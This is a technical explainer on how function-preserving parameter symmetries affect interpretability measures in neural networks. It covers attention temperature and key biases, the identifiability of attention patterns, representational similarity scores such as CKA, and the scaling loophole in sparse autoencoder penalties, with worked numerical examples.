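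QK normalization removes a query's length before it can affect the output, but that length can still affect training. In *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) trained a model with 17.65 million parameters while treating the query's root mean square as a constant when computing gradients. For any given weights, this gives the same outputs as the ordinary method, but the trained model's test loss was 0.060 nats per token higher. For a single token, this change to the gradient affects only the query's length. However, all tokens share W_Q, so the same update also changes the direction of other tokens' queries. They found no clear gap in loss when the model had a learnable scale.

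### Temperature

Attention multiplies the query-key dot products by a factor β, normally 1/√d_h, before applying softmax, so 1/β acts as a temperature. As β rises, the entropy of the attention pattern falls as the pattern concentrates on the token with the highest score. As β approaches zero, the pattern approaches a uniform average over the tokens.

Multiplying β by c and dividing W_Q by c leaves every score the same, because

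(cβ)(qᵢ/c)kⱼᵀ = βqᵢkⱼᵀ.

A head with β = 1 and the query (2, 1) therefore behaves exactly like a head with β = 10 and the query (0.2, 0.1). Neither the temperature nor the query norm has a meaning alone, so a comparison of two heads' learned temperatures, or of two models' average query norms, has to include the other factors in the product of β, query and key.

Query-key normalization without learned gains is an exception, because it fixes the lengths of the queries, so they can't offset a change in β. With 64 coordinates and β = 1/8, the scores must lie between −8 and 8, and a larger β allows a sharper attention pattern. If there are learned gains, rescaling them can offset a change in β.

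Changing the temperature without compensating for it changes the attention pattern and usually the output. Suppose a query gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1, and their values are the single numbers 4 and 0. The weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the output is 2.92. Tripling β makes the scores 6 and 3, the weights 0.953 and 0.047, and the output 3.81.

The output stays the same, or nearly so, only in special cases:

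| Case | Scores | Values | Output | Output with β tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 2.92 | 3.81 |
| Identical values | 2, 1 | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nearly saturated | 20, 0 | 4, 0 | 3.99999999 | 4.00000000 |
| Tied scores | 5, 5 | 4, 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the values are identical, the output is 4 for any weights, so it stays the same when the entropy of the attention pattern falls from 0.58 to 0.19 nats. In the nearly saturated case, the first token already has almost all the weight, so sharpening the pattern has almost no effect. But flattening it by dividing β by 10 makes the scores 2 and 0 and lowers the output to 3.52. All of these cases depend on the input, and a head that is saturated on one sentence may not be saturated on the next.

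Trained models differ in how close they come to saturation. Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights of several pretrained models by 1,000, which pushes softmax and the other nonlinearities towards their limits, and compared the hidden vectors before and after. In the last layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but 0.65 for RoBERTa, which is too low to treat its function as unchanged. It was 1.00 for the small language models they trained themselves. These results only indirectly support treating attention as saturated, because the test changed far more than the attention temperature and cosine similarity ignores changes in length.

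### What query and key lengths can still tell

The common scale of the queries is arbitrary, but differences in length between tokens can matter. For fixed keys, a longer query multiplies all of that token's scores by the same factor, so each token in effect has its own temperature. A longer key multiplies the scores its token receives from all queries. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, tested whether models use the key lengths. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped key lengths between tokens at the same position in different texts and kept the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with query-key normalization.

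In standard attention, then, the trained key lengths carry information the model needs. But the effect of exchanging them still depends on the coordinates. In the first example, both keys have length 1, so exchanging their lengths does nothing. In the stretched version of the same head, the lengths are 0.1 and 1. Exchanging them turns the keys into (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) and changes the scores from 2 and 1 to 20 and 0.1. The same experiment can therefore give very different results on two networks with identical outputs. RoPE reduces the range of possible coordinates but doesn't remove the problem, because one coordinate pair can still be stretched more than another.

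Query-key normalization, which removes the information in the lengths of queries and keys, also did little harm to models trained with it. At 7 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.90 with normalization and 2.89 with standard attention. At 190 million parameters, the normalized model did better, at 4.10 against 4.19. Training can apparently make up for most of what normalization removes. But Tao and colleagues got a lower loss at 7 billion parameters, 2.86, with a design that turns changes in the input's size into changes in the direction of the queries and keys.

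### A constant added to every key

Many models add a learned bias b to every key. The score becomes

qᵢ(kⱼ + b)ᵀ = qᵢkⱼᵀ + qᵢbᵀ,

and the second term is the same for every j. Softmax divides exponentials by their sum, so a constant t added to all the scores cancels:

exp(sⱼ + t) / Σₗ exp(sₗ + t) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ).

In the earlier example, with the query (2, 1) and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding the bias (5, 5) changes the keys to (6, 5) and (5, 6). The scores rise from 2 and 1 to 17 and 16, but the attention weights are still 0.731 and 0.269. Each key is now 7.8 times as long, and the cosine between the two has risen from 0 to 0.98. An analyst who groups tokens by the similarity of their keys would find two unrelated tokens before the change and two near-duplicates after it. An alarm for scores above 10 would also start to go off.

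In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) checked this on the language models RoBERTa and BART by overwriting all the key biases, in one version with random numbers between −5 and 5. The final hidden vectors changed by at most 0.0001, which they attribute to rounding. They then did the same to the query and value biases. The table shows a RoBERTa-large-based model's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

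| Biases replaced by random numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.6% |
| Key | 90.6% |
| Query | 41.0% |
| Value | 31.8% |

The query bias affects the attention weights because it adds a different amount to each key's score. The value bias is added unchanged to the head's output because the weights sum to 1.

RoPE breaks the cancellation if the model adds the bias before it rotates the keys. The bias term is then qᵢRbᵀ, where R depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the term differs from key to key. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) uses the identity that if a query and a bias both equal w, a relative rotation by the angle γ makes their dot product ‖w‖² cos γ. For w = (2, 0), the bias adds 4 to the score of a key at a relative angle of 0° and nothing at 90°. If these two keys would otherwise have equal scores, the bias changes their attention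 weights from 0.5 each to 0.98 and 0.02.

A key bias in such a model can make attention favor certain distances, so overwriting it changes the function the model computes. A bias added after the rotation would still cancel. Query-key normalization also prevents the cancellation if the bias is added before it, because adding b and then normalizing changes each key's direction by a different amount.

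### Different patterns, same output

The exact symmetries of attention don't change the pattern itself, except that reordering the heads moves it to another head. But the pattern can still be an unreliable measurement. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that many patterns can lead to the same head output on a given input.

Let a be the row of weights for one position over n tokens, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors vⱼW_O. The head writes aT to the stream. The rank of T is at most d_v, the number of value coordinates, because every row has passed through a vector of that size. If n is larger than d_v, some nonzero row ã satisfies ãT = 0, and then

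(a + ã)T = aT.

For a + ã to be a possible attention pattern, its entries must also be positive and add up to 1. To keep the total at 1, the entries of ã must add up to zero, which is one more equation, so at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions remain. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. BERT, the model that Brunner and colleagues studied, has 64 value coordinates per head and reads up to 512 tokens, so a 512-token input leaves at least 447 directions.

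Three tokens with one value coordinate are enough to see it. Let T be the column of values 0, 1 and 2.

| Pattern | Output for values 0, 1, 2 | Output for values 0, 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | 1 | 3 |
| (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) | 1 | 1.4 |

The first pattern gives the middle token the most attention, and the second gives it the least. The head outputs 1 in both cases, so switching between the patterns changes nothing downstream. Anyone who explains the output by the middle token's attention weight is relying on a difference that doesn't affect the output for this input.

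The last column shows that the two patterns give different outputs when the values change, so this is not a symmetry of the weights. Attention patterns are not parameters, and changing W_Q and W_K to produce the second pattern here would generally change the head's output on other inputs. Wang and Wang prove that, outside exceptional cases, two weight settings that give the same outputs on every input must also have the same attention patterns, up to the order of the heads, even though a single output does not determine the pattern.

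Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of a that doesn't affect the output. They project a onto the directions that T maps to zero and subtract the result, which leaves the "effective attention". Both patterns in the table have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). The first token's weight is 0 because its value is zero. These weights don't add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes this as a drawback and constructs a different projection, called efficient attention, whose result is again a probability distribution.

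In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical on Wikipedia texts shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the texts grew longer, up to the maximum of 128 tokens. A well-known finding is that BERT's middle layers seem to attend strongly to the separator token that marks the end of a text segment. This peak in raw attention disappeared in effective attention, which supports an earlier study's suggestion, based on gradients, that attention to the separator does nothing.

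*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that attention weights are identifiable when the text has no more tokens than the value vector has coordinates, so larger value vectors can keep the weights identifiable for longer texts. The value vectors must also be linearly independent. If two tokens have identical values, as in the temperature example, the weights can't be determined even when the text contains only those two tokens.

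### Which attention metrics survive

Analysts sometimes multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector, since a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. This measure is arbitrary because the matrix B can change the lengths without changing the output. For example, if two tokens have equal weights and the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), a B that stretches the first coordinate tenfold makes the first token look ten times as important, even though B⁻¹ in the output matrix undoes the stretch. Using the length of vⱼW_O instead avoids this problem. The overall scale of the residual stream can still change without affecting the network's outputs, and this multiplies all the lengths by a common factor, so each token's share of the total is more reliable than the raw number.

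The table covers standard attention, without RoPE or query-key normalization. "Logits" are the scores after multiplication by β.

| Metric | Matrix A between queries and keys | Matrix B between values and output | New key bias | β traded against queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key norm | changes | same | changes | same |
| Query norm | changes | same | same | changes |
| Logits | same | same | shift by a constant for each query | same |
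| Differences between one query's logits | same | same | same | same |
| Attention entropy | same | same | same | same |
| Attention × length of vⱼ | same | changes | same | same |
| Attention × length of vⱼW_O | same | same | same | same |
| Effective attention | same | same | same | same |

On a single long input, effective attention is the only measure that the head's output and the vectors vⱼW_O fully determine. Attention entropy passes every test in the table, but in the three-token example, two attention patterns with entropies of 1.04 and 0.95 nats produce the same output.

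## Scores that compare two representations

Activation norms and attention weights describe a single network. Researchers also compare networks with each other, or with brain recordings, to see whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Neurons in two networks have no natural pairing, so most comparison scores start from pairs of inputs.

Let H be the matrix of activations, with one row per neuron and one column per input. The representational similarity matrix, or RSM, is HᵀH. Its entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of their two activation vectors. For the network 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x), the inputs 1, 2 and −1 give the activations (2, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1). The first two inputs have a similarity of 8, and the third has a similarity of 0 with both. The size of the RSM depends only on the number of inputs, so one can compare the RSMs of networks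 with different widths.

Rotating or reordering the neurons leaves the dot products the same, but rescaling a single neuron changes them. If the first neuron's activations shrink tenfold and its outgoing weight grows tenfold, its contribution to the dot product falls from 8 to 0.08, while the network still computes the same function.

### CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance

The most widely used score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. One first subtracts each neuron's average over the inputs from its row. If H and G are the centered activations of two networks on the same inputs, K = HᵀH and L = GᵀG, the linear version is

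CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖·‖L‖) = ‖HGᵀ‖² / (‖HHᵀ‖·‖GGᵀ‖).

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two similarity matrices, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to bring it as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining distance.

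A small example shows how these scores differ. On four inputs, neuron a has activations (1, 1, 0, 0), b has (1, 0, 1, 0) and c has (1, 0, 0, 1). The first network consists of a and b, and the second of a and c. The values in the Procrustes column are computed after scaling each centered matrix to unit norm.

| Comparison | CKA | CCA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network with itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
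| First network with a copy whose neuron a is ten times larger | 0.71 | 1 | 0.67 |
| First network with the second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The same two, with neuron a ten times larger in both | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

In a ReLU network, each of these rescalings leaves the network's function unchanged if the outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate. CKA is then higher between the first network and the second than between the first network and its own rescaled copy. The effect on a copy grows with width. For a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, multiplying one neuron's activations by ten lowers the CKA with the original layer to 0.20.

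The next table also includes two related scores. Linear regression measures how well one network's activations predict the other's, and SVCCA applies CCA after dropping the smallest principal components.

| Score | Rotation or reordering | One factor for all neurons | Any invertible matrix, including separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM entries | same | change | change |
| Correlation between two RSMs | same | same | changes |
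| Linear CKA | same | same | changes |
| Procrustes distance | same | changes, unless one normalizes first | changes |
| Linear regression | same | same | same for the predicting network only |
| SVCCA | same | same | same only if it keeps the same subspace |
| CCA | same | same | same |

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of either layer, and this invariance is too broad. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, an invertible matrix can turn them into any other such set. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every score with this invariance then gives all such layers the same value. Two layers of 1,000 neurons, compared on 500 images, would typically get a perfect CCA score whatever they compute. Any score that is unchanged by both rotations and separate rescaling of each neuron has the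 same problem, because together these operations generate every invertible matrix.

Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the scale of different directions is worth measuring. Gradient descent learns along large directions first, and networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components. CKA could match corresponding layers of such networks, where the CCA-based scores failed. But this argument applies only to networks as training produces them, so it doesn't justify relying on CKA after someone has changed the coordinates.

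Tests of these scores against network behavior have not identified a clear best one. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checked whether scores track probe accuracy across layers or after principal components are deleted. CKA and CCA both fell short, and Procrustes distance did consistently well. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a later benchmark, in which none of more than 20 scores was consistently best when compared with differences in accuracy and in individual predictions.

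### Moving the score on purpose

CKA can change a great deal while a network keeps working. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues showed this in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) using stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a small linear layer into the upper half of another network. They stitched a trained image classifier to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the classifier's accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. By comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 for stitched pairs of separately trained networks of the same general type.

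A high score also doesn't guarantee that one representation can replace the other in the network. Rotating the activations keeps CKA at 1, but the next layer will usually fail on the rotated activations unless its weights are adjusted.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some activation vectors move and the rest stay put. Take a copy of a centered set of activations, leave a share ρ of the points in place, and move all the others the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the copy and the original approaches

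ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the unmoved points' mean) / (average squared length of all points) × √D,

where D is the effective number of dimensions of the original set. Suppose only one of 10,001 points stays in place, its length is typical, and D is 100. The limit is then 1/10,000 × 1 × 10 = 0.001. Since CKA subtracts the mean, moving that one point away from all the others has the same effect. A single outlier can therefore make two otherwise identical sets of activations look unrelated.

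Moving representations in a direction perpendicular to the next layer's weights doesn't change the outputs at all. One can also move a whole class of inputs parallel to the boundary that separates it from another class, and the same linear classifier will work equally well. Davari and colleagues also optimized networks to have chosen CKA values between layers, both high and low, with almost no change in behavior.

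These experiments did not show how much a score can change when the function stays exactly the same. Theiss and colleagues answered this question in 2026 for networks with one hidden layer.

### Adding, duplicating and scaling

Their starting point is that an RSM is a sum over neurons. If vⱼ lists neuron j's activations on all the inputs, then

HᵀH = Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ.

So to know how a function-preserving change affects the RSM, it is enough to know what it does to each neuron's list. Theiss and colleagues go through a long catalog of parameter symmetries and prove that, apart from reordering, all of them come down to three operations and their reverses. The neuron 3·ReLU(2x) illustrates each one:

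- Scaling changes the weights from (2, 3) to (0.2, 30), which multiplies the neuron's contribution to the RSM by 0.01.
- Duplication replaces the neuron with two copies whose outgoing weights are 1.5 each, which doubles its contribution.
- Addition brings in a new neuron, such as ReLU(x − 1), with an outgoing weight of zero. It has no effect on the output but contributes to the RSM.

The RSM of a ReLU network then splits into two sums,

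HᵀH = Σ γₗfₗfₗᵀ + Σ γₖuₖuₖᵀ.

The first, essential part has features fₗ that come from neurons whose switching boundaries matter to the function, and every network on the orbit must have at least one neuron for each such boundary. The second, auxiliary part comes from neurons the function doesn't need. Scaling can set every γ to any positive number. Duplication can still change the weights in whole-number steps when the activation function doesn't allow scaling.

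*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out in discussing this result that the function requires the "essential" features to be present but does not determine how heavily they count.

### The range of attainable scores

A network can be scored by the correlation between its RSM and a fixed reference RSM, perhaps from brain recordings. The score uses only the entries above the diagonal, one for each pair of inputs. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for a fixed function, the range of attainable scores widens with every added neuron until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the activation function, the inputs and the reference, but not on which function the network computes.

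If the inputs are affinely independent, the same function is compatible with correlations arbitrarily close to +1 and to −1, for every reference. Affinely independent means that no input is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. For example, three points in a plane are affinely independent if they don't lie on a line.

The proof raises the similarity of one pair of inputs at a time. If the inputs are affinely independent, then for any two of them there is a ReLU neuron that is active on only those two. Adding that neuron with an outgoing weight of zero raises the similarity of only that pair and leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose the pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) have similarities of 1, 0 and 0 in the network and 0, 0 and 1 in the reference, so the correlation is −0.5. Adding a neuron with an activation of 10 on inputs 2 and 3 and 0 on input 1 changes the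 network's similarities to 1, 0 and 100, which raises the correlation to 0.99996.

Inputs that depend on each other restrict this freedom. For example, suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and in the reference −1 and 1 are similar while 0 is unlike both. A ReLU neuron that is active on both −1 and 1 must also be active on 0, where its value is the average of the other two. Therefore no ReLU network with one hidden layer, however wide, can have a positive correlation with this reference.

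### The XOR example

XOR is a classification task with four inputs: A = (−1, −1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 1) and D = (1, 1). B and C, whose coordinates have opposite signs, belong to class 1, and A and D belong to class 0. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons from random initial weights. Of these, 296 reached a loss near zero and fell into six types. Three types depend only on the difference between the input's coordinates, x₂ − x₁, and the other three only on their sum, x₁ + x₂.

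One solution from each family, in simplified form, is

f(x) = 2·ReLU(p) − ReLU(p + √2) + 1/√2, with p = (x₂ − x₁)/√2,

g(x) = ReLU(q + √2) − 2·ReLU(q) − 1/√2, with q = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

The functions f and g both give about 0.71 for B and C and −0.71 for A and D. They are different functions, since at (0, 0) f gives −0.71 and g gives 0.71.

If we add g's first neuron, ReLU(q + √2), to the network for f with an outgoing weight of zero, the network still computes f at every input. The table lists the similarity of each pair of inputs and the correlation with g's RSM.

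| Network | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD | Correlation with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, two neurons | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.03 |
| f, with the added neuron | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.69 |
| f, with the added neuron ten times larger | 0 | 4 | 2 | 200 | 400 | 404 | 0.99995 |
| g, two neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The correlation between RSMs is −0.02 for the first and third networks, which compute exactly the same function, and almost 1 for the third and fourth, which compute different functions. Using this similarity score to judge whether the functions match would give the wrong answer in both cases. The general result about +1 and −1 does not cover the four XOR points, because they are not affinely independent (A + D = B + C). A separate theorem, which does cover them, shows that correlations arbitrarily close to 1 are always attainable if the reference comes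 from a network with the same activation function on the same inputs.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict this by proving that representational similarity implies functional similarity, but it defines the terms differently. Its representational similarity concerns how well one can reconstruct the whole input, and its functional similarity concerns the information preserved for a given task. Two networks can hold the same information about the input and still use different outgoing weights to compute different functions from it.

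### Choosing the smallest weights

The same paper by Theiss and colleagues also gives a way to make the RSM unique again, which is to compare only the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights on each orbit. For a neuron with one output, multiply the length of its incoming weights, including the bias, by its outgoing weight, and add up the results for neurons with the same switching boundary. Call the total β. Under a condition explained below, the orbit minimum of the squared weights is

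2·Σ|β|,

summed over the boundaries that matter. For the single neuron 3·ReLU(2x), this is 2 × 6 = 12, as before.

At this minimum, the auxiliary neurons have zero weights and contribute nothing to the RSM. Each essential feature is weighted in the RSM in proportion to |β|, which reflects its contribution to the function. The two neurons of f have |β| of 2 and √3, so the minimum squared weight norm is 7.46, excluding the output bias. The version with the enlarged extra neuron has a squared weight norm of 309. Moving it to the orbit minimum removes the extra neuron and returns the correlation with g to −0.03.

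The minimum-norm RSM is unique if the network has enough neurons to reach the minimum using only essential boundaries, and if the products of outgoing and incoming weights for those boundaries are linearly independent. All six XOR types satisfy both conditions, so each has one minimum-norm RSM at every width from two neurons up.

The second condition fails for a simple tent-shaped function,

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

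Multiplying each neuron's (incoming weight, bias) pair by its outgoing weight gives (1, 1), −2·(1, 0) and (1, −1), which sum to zero. Replacing x by −x therefore gives the same tent with the same weight norm. But at x = 2, all three neurons are active in the first version and none are active in the mirror image. Minimum-norm networks for this function have two possible RSMs if they have three to five neurons, and a continuous range of RSMs if they have six or more.

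### The linear case, and a reason to expect small weights

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) had already found the same pattern in linear networks. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, and many pairs of matrices solve the same task equally well, so the hidden activations W₁x can take almost any form. In one example, the activations for the items of a simple classification hierarchy form the outline of an elephant when plotted.

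Requiring the smallest squared weights removes this freedom. Write the best-fitting overall map as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where S holds the strengths of its main directions. The smallest weights are

W₁ = R√S·Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S·Rᵀ,

where the columns of R are perpendicular and have unit length. For inputs X, the RSM is XᵀVSVᵀX. R has dropped out because RᵀR = I, so the hidden activations can still rotate but their similarities are fixed.

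Braun and colleagues consider a second rule, which minimizes the size of the activations plus the outgoing weights. It also gives a unique RSM, but generally a different one unless the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance). Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get an imperfect similarity score because they satisfy different rules.

There is a practical reason to prefer small weights, which is robustness to noise in the weights themselves. For the single neuron with weights w and a, independent noise with standard deviation σ on both weights gives an average squared output error at x = 1 of about

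(w² + a²)σ².

With σ = 0.01, the typical error is 0.036 at (2, 3) and 0.30 at (0.2, 30). Braun and colleagues prove that in linear networks, when the weight noise on the two layers is suitably scaled, the solutions most robust to it are exactly those that satisfy the second rule. Robustness to input noise does not single out an RSM, because it depends only on the overall map. Good performance on new data does not single one out either.

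ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. Rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons with zero outgoing weight left the outputs the same but made accuracy fall faster as noise was added to the weights. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

### Attainable is not the same as reached

Theiss and colleagues describe what is possible on an orbit, but training may never produce networks near the extremes. In their XOR example, training produced f and g, but the researchers added the extra neuron by hand. The theorem also guarantees the full range only for wide networks. For P affinely independent inputs, the guarantee requires P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the function needs, which is 4,949 extra neurons for 100 images and 499,499 for 1,000. A large part of the range may be available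 with fewer.

Ordinary training probably favors solutions with less arbitrary representations. The digit classifiers of Braun and colleagues started from small weights, and after training their RSMs reflected the digit classes. CKA's success at matching layers across random starts also suggests this. A high or low score between two networks trained by the same procedure can therefore be informative. But f and g were also trained by the same procedure, and their RSMs are uncorrelated although both solve the task, so a low score between two trained networks is weak evidence that one of them has failed to learn something.

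Extending the theory to transformers would take more work. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and the known symmetries may not connect all the networks that compute a given function, so a feature that is essential on one orbit might be missing from another. The minimum-norm rule also can't be applied to weights that feed directly into a normalization layer, because their norm has no minimum.

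## What a penalty on internals really penalizes

Weight decay, sparsity penalties and activation matching all add a number computed from a network's internals to the training loss. If that number can fall without changing the function, training can lower it that way. How much the penalty still affects the function depends on how low the number can go on the orbit.

### The task loss is flat along the orbit

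Let θ stand for all the weights, L for the task loss and g·θ for the weights after a function-preserving change g. The outputs stay the same, so the loss does too:

L(g·θ) = L(θ).

Scalings, rotations and the invertible matrices in attention can all start from no change and grow gradually. Follow such a path from θ, and let v be the direction in which the weights begin to move. The loss is constant along the path, so its derivative is zero, and the chain rule gives

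∇L(θ)·v = 0.

The gradient of the task loss is therefore perpendicular to every direction in which the orbit leaves θ. (Permutations have no such direction, because they jump from one setting to another.)

For the one-neuron network, the loss ½(wa − 6)² has the gradient (wa − 6)·(a, w). Raising w and lowering a by the same small percentage moves the weights in the direction (w, −a), which is perpendicular to the gradient because their dot product is (wa − 6)(aw − wa) = 0. At (w, a) = (1, 5), for example, the gradient is (−5, −1) and the orbit runs in the direction (1, −5).

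*Directions That Don't Drift* (Guerrero, 2026) proves the general statement and checks it on a small attention model, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the scores unchanged. The share of the gradient along that rotation was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Replacing the gradient with a random pair of matrices gave a share of 0.35, so the calculation would have detected a real component. The proof shows that there is nothing to project away, which refutes some researchers' argument that ordinary optimizers waste part of each step on symmetries and that better ones should remove that part. Rotating the queries alone does change the function, and mistakenly removing the component along that rotation would have discarded about 24% of the gradient available to Guerrero's optimizer.

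Now add a penalty λR to the loss. The total gradient is ∇L + λ∇R, and along v only the second term remains. The task loss does not resist the penalty there, however small λ is. With the penalty ½λ(w² + a²) on the single neuron and infinitely small gradient steps, the task terms cancel and

d(w² − a²)/dt = −2λ(w² − a²).

From (0.2, 30), the imbalance of about 900 decays exponentially towards zero. A smaller λ only makes this slower.

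Real optimizers take finite steps, and Adam's are not perpendicular to the orbit. At (1, 5), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), which has a component along the orbit's direction there, (1, −5). So weights can drift along an orbit even without a penalty, but the task loss still does not counteract a penalty that moves them along it.

### The orbit minimum is the penalty on the function

The orbit minimum of a penalty is

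R_min(θ) = the lowest value of R(g·θ) over all changes g,

or the limit, if R approaches a lowest value without reaching it. Since L is the same everywhere on an orbit, minimizing L + λR over all weights amounts to finding the orbit with the lowest L + λR_min and then moving to the lowest point on it. R_min is therefore the penalty on the function, and R − R_min affects only the coordinates. This assumes that training can reach the whole orbit, which it often can't if some weights are frozen.

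| Penalty on the single neuron | Value at (2, 3) | Orbit minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at x = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| w² + a² | 13 | 2·\|wa\| = 12 |
| (wa)² | 36 | (wa)² = 36 |

Penalizing the activation doesn't change which function is best, whatever the value of λ. It can still change which function training finds, as weight decay does for weights that feed a normalization layer. Penalizing w² + a² does affect which function is best, but it effectively penalizes |wa|. A penalty on (wa)² is invariant, so it penalizes the quantity in its formula. The proof above applies to any smooth invariant penalty as well as to the loss, so the gradient of such a penalty has no component along the orbit.

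### The scaling loophole in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few feature directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because these features are often easier to interpret than neurons. An encoder with a ReLU computes an activation fᵢ for each feature, ideally zero for most of them, and a linear decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds up the results. The usual training loss is

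‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ,

where x is the original activation vector and x̂ the reconstruction. The second term is the L1 penalty. It stands in for the number of active features, which has no useful gradient.

Each feature is a ReLU neuron, so one can rescale it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that shrinking the encoder's outputs and enlarging the decoder's weights to compensate can make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small.

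| Feature activation | Decoder direction | Reconstruction | Active features | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | (60, 80) | (3, 4) | 1 | 0.05 |

An SAE with a thousand active features could lower its penalty in the same way, so the orbit minimum is zero and the penalty does not favor sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same ambiguity affects the other differentiable substitutes for a count of active features, such as a sum of logarithms.

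The common solution, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues also use, is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. This fixes the coordinates and rules out the second row of the table. Another is to weight each activation by the length of its direction and penalize Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which is 5 in both rows. This weighted penalty equals the unweighted one when the directions have length 1, but rescaling doesn't change it, so it needs no constraint.

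Lu and colleagues also list a penalty on the squared decoder weights. That closes the loophole but changes what the L1 term means. Suppose a feature has an average activation of m when its direction has length 1. Multiplying its activation by c and dividing its direction by c gives a total cost of λ₁cm + λ₂/c², whose lowest value is

3·λ₂^(1/3)·(λ₁m/2)^(2/3).

The penalty now grows with the two-thirds power of m. Two features that average 1 each incur a 26% larger penalty than one feature that averages 2, whereas with unit-length directions the penalties are equal. The same L1 term can therefore penalize two SAEs differently, depending on how their developers handled the scale. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, accordingly advises researchers to record how they normalized the decoder.

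Even with the scale fixed, the L1 penalty makes feature activations too small, an effect known as shrinkage. For one feature of unit length with activation f and an input of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE reconstructs 0.5 instead of 1. Unlike the loophole, shrinkage changes the output, so it trades worse reconstruction for a lower penalty.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues address shrinkage with a gated SAE, in which one part of the encoder determines which features are on and another estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. That part affects the main reconstruction only through whether its values are above zero, so training could lower the penalty by shrinking those values towards zero without switching any feature off. An extra loss term prevents this by requiring the same values to give a good reconstruction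 when passed through the decoder. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs removed shrinkage and typically needed half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction.

Once the scale is fixed, an L1 penalty can also help select among solutions that reconstruct the data equally well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies SAEs that keep only the 64 largest feature activations for each input, with no penalty on activation size. In many language models, a few huge activations put most of the variance along one direction, and an SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. For example, to produce (10, 0), it can use the direction (1, 0) with an activation of 10, or the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with activations of 8.33 each. Both are exact, but the activations add up to 10 in the first case and 16.7 in the second,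 so an L1 penalty would favor the first.

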